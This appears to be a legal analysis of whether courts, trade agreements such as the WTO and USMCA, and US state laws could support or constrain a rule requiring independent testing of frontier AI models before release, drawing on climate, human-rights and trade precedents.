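The campaign group Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, tried to extend *Urgenda* to a company. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including the emissions from customers burning its fuel. The Convention binds states and not companies, so the claimants argued that human rights shaped an "unwritten standard of care" that Shell owed, as TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice* (2024) explains. To decide what that standard required, the judges relied partly on the UN's non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights, which they held were relevant whether or not Shell had endorsed them.

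The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024, a decision Mussi (2026) examines in *Is the Glass Half Full?*. The court accepted that Shell had an obligation to limit its emissions but refused to set a percentage. The 45% figure was a global average, and New Law Journal (2024) quotes the court's finding that "this percentage does not apply to every country and every business sector individually". For instance, a company that sold more gas to customers who were giving up coal might increase its own emissions while reducing global emissions.

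The Court of Appeal also doubted that the order would work. Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026) reports that the court accepted Shell's argument that other suppliers could meet the demand if Shell sold less fuel. A government that allows an untested AI model could make the same argument, because users may be able to reach that model, or a similar one, through a foreign service.

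Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argues that the judges should have treated the scientific disagreement as a range and chosen a figure within it, as the courts did in *Urgenda* (Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*). He has a point, since *Urgenda* also turned a group's target into a duty for one member. But governments had repeatedly endorsed the *Urgenda* range for a defined group of countries, and the Netherlands had applied it to itself. Nobody had agreed on a comparable range for oil companies.

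The Dutch Supreme Court heard the appeal on 22 May 2026 but has not yet decided it. Shell argued at the hearing that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast an adviser's opinion in late 2026 or early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. If the judges restore a figure for emissions cuts, claimants in other fields will find it easier to argue that rough agreement is enough.

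Courts elsewhere in Europe disagree about their role in setting companies' climate duties. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to set such duties for BMW and Mercedes, according to Chambers. A month later a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*).

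### Courts that give non-binding texts less weight

Canada signed both the Call and the Paris Call, but its Supreme Court has left judges little room to rely on them. In *Québec inc.* (2020), a company faced a minimum fine of about C$30,000 for doing construction work without the right licence. It argued that the fine was cruel and unusual punishment under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. All nine judges held that the Charter's protection against such punishment covers only human beings, but they disagreed about how to use international sources.

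The five judges in the majority wrote that courts must begin with the Charter's text and can use foreign and international material only to support or confirm the result. They gave the most weight to treaties that bind Canada, since courts presume that the Charter protects rights at least as well as those treaties do. Judges may find non-binding texts persuasive, but should explain why they are using them and how much weight the texts deserve. The majority was also wary of international texts written after the 1982 Charter. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for three judges, objected that this ranking was new and would discourage courts from learning from others. Under the majority's approach, the Call would carry the least weight because it is both recent and non-binding.

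American courts give non-binding agreements even less weight. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a Mexican doctor sued over his abduction to the United States, which American drug agents had arranged. He relied on a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue for certain violations of international law, and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which condemns arbitrary detention. The US Supreme Court said that the Declaration does not itself impose legal obligations. It noted that Eleanor Roosevelt, who led the drafting, had described the Declaration as a statement of principles and not a treaty.

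American judges refused to base a claim on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although it is the best-known non-binding text in the world. They required a rule as widely accepted and as clearly defined as the few that American lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, such as the ban on piracy. A request for "mandatory" testing of "frontier" models that defined neither term would easily fail that standard.

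*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the case about the pesticide methyl bromide, is closer to the testing rule because it involved a statute. Congress had allowed the environmental agency to exempt some uses of the pesticide "to the extent consistent with" the Montreal Protocol, but the appeals court did not accept that these words made the treaty members' later decisions enforceable. A statute that mentioned only "international commitments on AI" would be an even weaker basis for enforcing the Call.

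An American claimant would also face a more basic problem, because *Urgenda* depended on the state's duty to protect people from known dangers. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), where social workers had failed to remove a boy from a father who beat him, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. Without a binding duty to protect, an American judge would have no duty to interpret in light of an international declaration.

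### World opinion in Roper v. Simmons

The US Supreme Court has considered world opinion even when the United States stood alone. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he murdered a woman in Missouri, and a court there sentenced him to death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that executing people for crimes they committed as children was cruel and unusual punishment.

Justice Anthony Kennedy observed that the United States was the only country that still officially allowed the death penalty for juvenile offenders. Only seven others had executed juvenile offenders since 1990, and all had since abolished the penalty for juveniles or publicly disavowed it. He cited the UN children's rights convention, which the United States had not ratified, and another treaty whose ban on executing juvenile offenders it had expressly refused to accept. But he described world opinion as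 confirming a conclusion he had reached on domestic grounds. Thirty states already rejected the death penalty for juveniles, and he considered young offenders less culpable than adults.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented and rejected the idea that American law should conform to the rest of the world's. He accused the majority of citing foreign law only when it suited them, since they ignored other countries' stricter rules on abortion. He also argued that the elected branches had considered the treaty rules and declined them, which was evidence against a national consensus. Two other justices joined him. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented separately but accepted that foreign law could be relevant.

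An administration opposed to AI rules would use Scalia's point about refusal. President Trump has recently and explicitly opposed "globalist regulation", so a judge who relied on the Call would be adopting a policy that the president had publicly rejected. Kennedy's approach does not help supporters of testing much. He had nearly universal agreement on a clear prohibition and substantial support among American states, while they have 20 governments and an ambiguous request. The Supreme Court has also moved well to the right since 2005, and its present majority would probably prefer Scalia's view.

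### Legitimate expectations

A claimant might argue instead that a government should keep its promises. In many common-law countries, a public authority that has led people to expect certain treatment may have to hear from them before it acts differently. Lawyers call this the doctrine of legitimate expectation, and the High Court of Australia once extended it to international promises.

*Teoh* (1995) concerned Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian living in Australia with his Australian wife and seven children. Officials refused him permanent residence because of a heroin conviction. Australia had ratified the UN children's rights convention, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, but its parliament had not made that rule domestic law. Most of the judges held that ratification was a positive statement to the world and to the Australian people that the government would act in line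 with the convention. If officials did not intend to treat the children's interests as a primary consideration, they first had to give the family a chance to argue against that course.

*Teoh* did not guarantee anyone a particular result, and the judges said the government could displace the expectation by announcing a different policy. Ministers did so about a month later, stating that ratifying a treaty created no such expectation. Judges have since cut back the doctrine. In *Lam* (2003), four members of the High Court criticised the reasoning in *Teoh*, and in 2015 the court discouraged judges from using legitimate expectations at all to decide what fairness requires.

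The Australian prime minister signed the Call, but a claimant who relied on *Teoh* would have to extend a weakened precedent. Teoh's family could point to the children's convention, a treaty that Australia had ratified, whereas the Call does not require ratification. The convention also set out how officials should make decisions like the one about Teoh. The leaders' request for testing is addressed to companies and gives officials no such instruction. There may also be no decision to challenge, because a developer does not need a minister's permission to offer a model in Australia.

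A similar claimant would gain little more in Canada. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to treat the same children's convention as a government promise about how officials would decide a deportation case, but used the convention's values to help judge whether the decision was reasonable. At most, a Canadian court would probably use an AI declaration in the same way, and only if an official had made a decision that the court could review.

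### A citizen's case against a signatory government

Suppose a developer offers an untested frontier model in the Netherlands, and a citizens' group sues the government for allowing it. The claimants could hardly find a more favourable setting, because the prime minister signed the Call, the Netherlands also joined the Paris Call, and Dutch judges already have *Urgenda* as a precedent.

| What the court needs | In *Urgenda* | In the AI case |
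|---|---|---|
| A binding duty | Convention rights to life and private life | The same rights |
| A known risk to residents | The government conceded it | The government would probably dispute its size |
| An authoritative scientific standard | An IPCC scenario | Expert reports that set no limit |
| International agreement on a minimum | A 25–40% cut, repeated for years | A general request for testing |
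| The government's own earlier standard | A 30% target until 2011 | Signatures on two declarations |
| A result that judges can order | A 25% cut by any means | No agreed level of acceptable risk |

The declarations would help most in proving that the government knew of the risk. Duties under Articles 2 and 8 depend on what a state knew, and a government whose leader has called for mandatory testing would find it hard to deny knowing of the danger. The claimants could also cite the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, which allows non-binding standards to inform a state's duty of care. They would not have to prove that a disaster was certain, because the Dutch judges accepted that a state may have to act even when the harm is uncertain.

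Still, they would have to show that this model posed a real risk to people's lives or welfare. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI agents can break into computer systems, but it is only indirect evidence that a commercial model in the Netherlands endangers lives.

The biggest weakness in the case would be the lack of an agreed number. The IPCC scenario gave judges a figure for how much developed countries should cut emissions, and a date. An international group of experts has published reports on AI safety since the Bletchley summit, but its job is to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The Call sets no threshold or pass mark, and a judge who supplied them would be making the political choices that the Supreme Court left to government and parliament.

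The AI summits could have produced something like the climate range. If governments had agreed in Paris on the risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul, and reaffirmed them in New Delhi, a claimant could now argue that a minimum standard exists.

The form of the order would also be a problem. In *Urgenda*, the government could choose how to cut emissions, for example by closing power stations or taxing fuel. Dutch judges could not order a ban on untested models, because they cannot order parliament to enact a particular rule. They could declare the lack of any protection unlawful, or order the government to achieve a result, but that result would have to be measurable.

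The Dutch government would also have a good argument under EU law. In *Urgenda* it relied on its EU climate target and lost, because EU law let member states adopt stricter targets. The AI Act, however, sets common rules for general-purpose models and gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce them. The government could argue that it was not free to impose a stricter test and that the claimants should complain to the Commission.

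The claimants would have a better chance if they asked only that ministers assess the risks of frontier models and publish their reasons for allowing untested ones. A court could reasonably order this. The Dutch Supreme Court held in *Urgenda* that a state may have to explain why its policy is adequate, and the government lost partly because it could not. Such an order would embarrass a government that had signed the Call and done nothing, but ministers could comply and still leave the models on sale.

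Even this might fail in Australia. Torres Strait Islanders brought a climate case there, partly inspired by *Urgenda*. In July 2025 a Federal Court judge found that earlier governments had set emissions targets without properly considering the best available science, but he dismissed the claim because Australian negligence law did not let him impose a duty of care over core government policy.

A claimant's position is much stronger when a statute already requires an assessment. On 13 November 2026, the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields in a case about environmental impact assessments (Green 2026, *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*). Norway had binding rules on what such an assessment must cover, so the judges did not have to derive the requirement from international declarations. If Norway enacted the testing rule, a court could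 check in the same way whether a developer had completed the required test.

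## Whether the limit can lawfully be applied to foreign AI companies

Suppose Australia enacts the testing rule, and it keeps an American developer's newest model off the market. General international law allows this even if the servers are in Texas, so the main obstacle is trade agreements, especially those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States and China. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so the developer would have to persuade the US government to file one.

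*Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021), a book chapter on how the WTO agreements might apply to AI, argues that AI should not be exempt from trade law and that governments should regulate foreign AI and make it "locally responsible". These positions are compatible because WTO members may regulate for safety as long as they do not discriminate unfairly or restrict trade more than they need to.

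### Whether a model is a good or a service

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers product rules and the tests used to check compliance with them. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those a company supplies from abroad over the internet.

Which agreement covers AI models is unresolved, according to *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*. The same question arose earlier for digital products. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that WTO members set up a work programme on electronic commerce that was meant to settle it, and were still negotiating 25 years later.

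Whether an AI model counts as a good or a service probably depends on how it reaches the customer. Someone in Sydney who asks a chatbot a question gets an answer from a computer abroad and receives no object, which looks like a service. A household robot with a model inside it is a good. Open-weight models are the hardest to classify, because the customer downloads a file and receives no object, but the same file sold on a disk would be a good.

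A single rule can also fall under both GATT, which covers goods, and GATS, which covers services. In a 1997 dispute over Canada's tax on certain magazines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the two agreements' obligations can apply side by side. A testing rule for every frontier model would cover both chatbots and robots, so its drafter should assume it must satisfy both. GATS matters more commercially because developers sell most access to frontier models online.

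### What the TBT Agreement requires

Under the TBT Agreement, a pass mark that sets required product characteristics is a "technical regulation", and the test of whether a model meets it is a "conformity assessment procedure". The agreement has similar rules for both.

Article 2.2 says that a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. Legitimate objectives include national security and human health or safety, so the testing rule's objective would easily qualify. The dispute would be about whether the rule restricts trade more than necessary to achieve that objective.

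In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body explained how to judge whether a rule is necessary. Mexico had complained about American rules for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", and proposed that the United States also allow a label from a regional dolphin agreement. The Appellate Body found that this alternative would protect dolphins less, because tuna caught by chasing and encircling dolphins could then carry a label, so it did not prove that the American rule was excessive. It also held that a rule can be necessary even if it achieves its aim only in part.

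Both points help Australia. The United States would probably propose that Australia rely on the safety results that developers publish. Australia could answer that this would restrict trade less but also protect people less, because each developer would be judging its own product. Australia would need some evidence that independent testing catches some dangerous models, but would not have to show that it catches all of them.

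Two further provisions encourage countries to use international standards. Article 2.4 requires WTO members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues an objective named in Article 2.2 and is "in accordance with relevant international standards". The other side can rebut this presumption.

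"In accordance with" is a stricter condition than "as a basis for". A country that starts from a standard and adds its own requirements may satisfy Article 2.4 but still lose the presumption.

### Whether an AI declaration is an international standard

If the Call for Control were a relevant international standard, a signatory could copy it into law and claim the presumption. Supporters of treating it as one can cite *EC–Sardines* (2002). EU law reserved the name "sardines" on tins for a species caught mainly around Europe. Peru, which canned a Pacific species, relied on a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, that allowed names such as "Pacific sardines". The EU argued that a standard counted only if the standards body had adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a note in the TBT Agreement says that the agreement also covers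 documents "not based on consensus", so Peru won without having to prove that every government had accepted the standard.

So the absence of the United States would not by itself disqualify a text. But *US–Tuna II* set conditions that the Call cannot meet. The judges held that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation. That body's membership must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, without discrimination and at every stage of the standard's development. The regional dolphin agreement failed this test because a new country could join only if the existing parties invited it.

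The ruling also makes *EC–Sardines* less safe to rely on, because the WTO Appellate Body expressly left open whether an "international" standard must be based on consensus, and gave weight to a 2000 decision by WTO members that lists consensus among the principles for developing one. Standards bodies define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, but it would be hard to argue that the home government of the leading developers is not an important part of those interests.

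The table compares the two autumn declarations with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a standardising body approve it? | No, political leaders signed it | No, governments, companies and civil-society groups signed it | Yes |
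| Could every WTO member help draft it? | No | No | Yes, through national standards bodies |
| Does it contain rules for repeated use? | No, it makes general requests | A few, mostly without detail | Yes |
| Does it require an independent test of each model before release? | It asks companies for something close | It asks for independent evaluation at no fixed point | No |

New endorsers of the Call can only accept a text that others wrote. The G7 and the OECD also fail the membership condition, since neither is open to every country that wants to join.

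ISO/IEC 42001 almost certainly qualifies as an international standard. American experts have little basis for claiming they were excluded, because the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of the committee that wrote it. But the standard covers how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records, and auditors certify the organisation without testing its models for dangerous capabilities. A signatory that required certification could claim the presumption for that requirement, but not for an independent test that the standard does not include.

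The United States could argue that Article 2.4 obliges Australia to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of a test. Under *EC–Sardines*, it would have to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate, which is difficult because a company with excellent records can still release a dangerous model. The argument could become stronger, because Article 2.4 also covers standards whose completion is imminent, and ISO and the IEC have been working on a series about testing AI. If they produced a usable test for frontier models, Australia would need a good reason not to use it.

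A new AI body could also write a standard that qualifies. The judges in *US–Tuna II* said that standardisation need not be a body's main function and that a single standard can be enough. The TBT Agreement has no closed list of approved bodies. Canada's proposed technology stability board could therefore qualify if every WTO member were free to join from the beginning. The United States could not disqualify the board by declining to join, although its opposition would raise the question of consensus again.

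A text that does not qualify as a standard can still serve as evidence. When Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, several tobacco-exporting countries complained to the WTO. Australia claimed the presumption because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty had recommended that governments consider plain packaging. In 2018 the panel held that Australia had not shown that the guidelines were a standard for plain packaging, but it treated them as some support for its conclusion that the measure could reduce smoking. The panel ruled for Australia, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020.

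A panel could realistically use the Call in the same way, as evidence that governments regard testing as a sensible response to a real risk. The Call would carry less weight than the tobacco guidelines, because those belonged to a treaty with about 180 parties and recommended the very measure in dispute.

### The defences for services

Under GATS, every member must treat like services from all other members equally, with some exceptions. A member's duties to open its market and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own apply only to the sectors it has listed. Many governments listed sectors in the early 1990s without foreseeing online trade. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* reports that negotiators then considered cross-border supply insignificant for most services, and that about 30% of members' market-access commitments on cross-border supply have no limitations.

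Lawyers could argue about whether an old commitment on computer or data-processing services covers a chatbot. A 2009 ruling against China suggests it might. China had promised to open the distribution of sound recordings, and the Appellate Body interpreted that promise as covering music sold online.

*US–Gambling* (2005) shows that an old trade commitment can bind a government in ways it did not expect. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws prevented its companies from taking bets over the internet. The United States denied that it had ever opened this market, but the Appellate Body found that a broad commitment on recreational services included gambling. It treated the ban on remote betting as a quota of zero, which broke the commitment. Australia could argue that the testing rule is different because any model that passes may be sold. That argument would be weak if the rule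 took effect before Australia had licensed any evaluators, because no model could then pass.

If a panel did find a breach, Australia would need one of the exceptions in Article XIV of GATS:

- A measure may be necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The second ground requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.
- It may be necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health.
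- It may be necessary to secure compliance with laws, including safety laws, that are themselves consistent with GATS.

Australia could rely on the compliance exception only if the test helped to enforce a separate safety law, so the exception is less useful than its mention of safety suggests. The public order exception fits the danger of cyberattacks on banks or hospitals well, and the exception for protecting human life fits the danger of AI helping people make biological weapons.

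Australia would then have to prove necessity. In *US–Gambling*, the judges weighed the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributed to that aim and how much it restricted trade. They then compared the measure with any alternative the complaining country had proposed. They accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. But each exception also has an opening condition, usually called the chapeau, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The United States failed to meet this condition because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

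*EC–Seal Products* (2014) ended in much the same way. The EU had banned most seal products because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel, and Canada and Norway, which have both since signed the Call for Control, brought complaints. The case fell under the general trade agreement on goods, which has a nearly identical exception for public morals. The Appellate Body did not make the EU prove a risk to morals as a government might prove a risk to health, and it accepted the ban as necessary. But the EU had exempted seals hunted by Inuit communities, and in practice this benefited Greenland much more than Canada. The EU lost on that point, rewrote the exemption and kept the ban.

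A signatory could cite the Call and opinion polls to show moral concern about uncontrolled AI. A safety argument would probably be stronger, since a test can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack but not whether selling it is immoral. The two cases suggest that Australia should worry more about its exemptions than about the main rule. In both, the judges accepted a complete or nearly complete ban but objected to the exceptions the government had allowed.

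Governments can also invoke the separate GATS exception for national security. It covers a short list of situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations, and a 2019 panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that panels may review its use. A permanent testing requirement for commercial products does not fit that list well.

### Why it helps to negotiate with the outside power

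The United States has itself faced a complaint about a safety condition for imports. In the 1990s it barred shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles as American boats did, mainly by fitting nets with an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but held that the United States had discriminated unjustifiably, because it had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas and made no comparable effort with the four Asian countries. The United States had also given some Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the Asian countries only four months.

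The United States kept the ban, began serious talks with countries around the Indian Ocean, and agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles as effectively as its own. Malaysia complained again because the talks had not produced an agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. It held that a country has to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement but does not have to succeed, because otherwise any negotiating partner could veto the measure by refusing to agree.

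This is the most useful ruling for signatories of the Call, because it means an outside power cannot block the testing rule by refusing to negotiate. The Appellate Body also drew on non-binding texts such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, which calls for international consensus on cross-border environmental problems as far as possible.

The Call is weak evidence of serious negotiation, since its sponsors did not put it to a conference where the United States and China had seats. If Australia agreed common tests with Canada and never approached Washington, it would repeat the American mistake. It should send Washington a draft, offer it the same terms as Canada and keep a record of the replies. Washington is hostile to global AI rules, so the offer may well fail, but a refusal would help Australia's defence.

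The shrimp rulings concern discrimination and require a country that negotiates with some exporters to make a comparable effort with the others. Although the Appellate Body held in *US–Gambling* that the United States did not have to consult Antigua before banning remote betting, that finding concerned whether the ban was necessary. Talks with an uncertain outcome were not an alternative that would have protected Americans in the meantime.

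Under the WTO's TBT Agreement, a country planning a rule that may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard must notify other members and consider their comments, unless the matter is urgent. Members can also raise concerns in the TBT Committee without starting a formal dispute. They discussed 79 such concerns at its November 2026 meeting, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) points out that WTO discussions of AI have so far mostly been about e-commerce. A notified testing rule would give the Committee something more concrete to discuss.

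### Source-code clauses

Some trade agreements restrict what an evaluator may demand to see. Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, no party may require access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling the company's software. Governments wrote such clauses mainly to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over trade secrets, but a compulsory test before sale is the kind of condition they describe.

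Whether the clause applies depends on how the evaluator tests the model. An evaluator can often give the model tasks and study the results, which requires no source code. Some deeper tests need the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are probably not source code, since no programmer writes them. But the USMCA does not define "source code", and a developer would certainly argue that it includes weights.

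An exception in the USMCA lets a regulatory body require a company to make source code or an algorithm available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. A private evaluator may not count as a regulatory body, and a routine test of every model may not be "specific". Canada could avoid most of the risk by having evaluators test models without access to their code, and having the regulator itself request the code when a result raises concern.

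Among the signatories, this clause matters most for Canada. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that includes Canada, Australia and Singapore, has a source-code clause limited largely to mass-market software, but neither the United States nor China is a member. The United States has also become less supportive of these clauses. In 2023 it withdrew its support for one in the WTO's e-commerce talks, partly to leave room for regulating technology companies, and the resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce has none. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that 60 WTO members had agreed to that text by May 2026.

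### What a ruling is worth without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, and the United States again refused, saying the body had invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

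WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can block the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. According to Mail & Guardian, a WTO official counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, though many governments choose not to appeal. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said it is a myth that the system does not function, but conceded that people are right to worry about these appeals (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)).

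If the United States won a case against Australia's testing rule, Australia could therefore appeal into the void and keep the rule. The United States could not then get the WTO's permission to retaliate, though it might impose tariffs without permission. The appeal would hurt Australia diplomatically, since it has long criticised others for using this tactic.

A Chinese complaint would be more dangerous. China, the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore have joined an interim arrangement, the MPIA, whose members agree to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the outcome. It has 61 members, and arbitrators have resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China also sues over rules that hurt its exporters. It brought a case against Türkiye, another signatory of the Call, over restrictions on electric vehicles,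 and the panel reported in July 2026.

Even a final WTO ruling has limited force, since it generally requires a country to change its measure but not to compensate companies for past losses. The United States never fully complied with the ruling against it in *US–Gambling*. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the American economy. A small signatory that lost to the United States would be far more exposed to retaliation.

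Canada would have less room to evade a USMCA ruling, because the agreement has its own panels and their rulings cannot be appealed. In December 2024 a USMCA panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn, and Mexico withdrew them about seven weeks later.

### Three versions of the testing rule

The simplest version applies to every developer above the same threshold and accepts only tests done by evaluators in the regulating country. It would probably be lawful, even though most of the affected companies are American or Chinese. A product rule can lawfully affect imports more than domestic products if the difference comes entirely from a legitimate, even-handed distinction. The threshold would therefore need a technical justification. The United States once banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which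 were mostly American. It lost the resulting trade dispute because menthol cigarettes also attract young smokers. A Canadian threshold set just above the models of Cohere, a Toronto developer, would be open to the same complaint unless Canada could show that those models were less dangerous.

The refusal to accept foreign tests is the weaker part of this version. Under Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, a country must accept test results from other members whenever possible, provided it is satisfied that their procedures give assurance equivalent to that of its own. A developer that had already passed a demanding American test would have a good argument that repeating it in Sydney would add cost but little safety.

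A rule that accepts equivalent tests done abroad is the easiest to defend, because it restricts trade less and follows the change that led the WTO to uphold the American shrimp ban. Australia could publish criteria for equivalence, ask for the underlying results rather than accept a developer's word, and give reasons when it refuses. It could assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, and also require expertise in frontier models. GATS lets countries recognise one another's certifications but requires them to give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate similar terms. So if Australia recognised tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it would have to consider an American or Chinese request on the same criteria.

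Exempting developers from signatory states would very probably be unlawful. It would treat an untested German model better than an untested American one, although Germany's signature on the Call does not make the German model safe. Brazil made a similar exemption to its ban on imports of retreaded tyres, which it had imposed partly because discarded tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. It exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. In 2007 the Appellate Body held that the exemption was unjustifiable discrimination because it had nothing to do with protecting health. Australia would have a weaker justification than Brazil, which was complying with a binding ruling, because the Call would not oblige Australia to exempt anyone.

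Australia could replace the exemption with one for models from any country that legally requires an equivalent test. A German developer would then qualify only if the law applying to it required such a test, and an American developer could qualify even if its government never signed the Call.

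## How an agreement reaches into a country that did not join

The US government signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, and no other country can make it adopt the testing rule. The declarations can still affect developers in the United States, because American states make their own laws and American companies can sign a text their government refused to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call.

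### International standards in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

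The law doesn't specify which standards a company must follow, and a company could probably comply by explaining that it follows very few. But it must also comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that it follows a particular voluntary ISO standard, following it would become a duty under California law. The duty would last only until Anthropic changed the framework, which it can do by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

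SB 53 does not define "international standards." ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, clearly qualifies. The Call for Control probably doesn't, for much the same reasons it would fail as a standard at the WTO. A lawyer might do better to argue that the Paris Call is an "industry-consensus" practice, because ten AI companies signed it, but Google and Meta did not, which makes a consensus hard to claim.

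The law gives international standards one other role. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and must consider thresholds in international standards when it does. A federal definition would take priority if it fitted the law's purposes. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own, but the law does not provide this option for foreign or international schemes.

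The legislature's stated reasons for SB 53 mention no international declaration. They rely on a California working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after he vetoed a broader bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). One of the legislature's findings is that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. Companies had promised governments such frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that promise probably helped to spread the practice that California then made compulsory. This is some of the best evidence that an international text has shaped American law on frontier AI, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their frameworks in 2023 and California might have passed much the same law anyway.

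New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains the same clause on international standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Supporters also cited the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* quotes the report on the danger of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

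Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely tracks the California and New York laws, but the summary of framework requirements in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) does not mention international standards. Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028 and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

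Of the three state laws, Illinois's comes closest to the testing rule, but it requires an annual compliance audit rather than a test of each new model. A developer could release a model in March and not be audited until November.

### Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws, and its lawyers rely mainly on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also makes states whose AI rules count as "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

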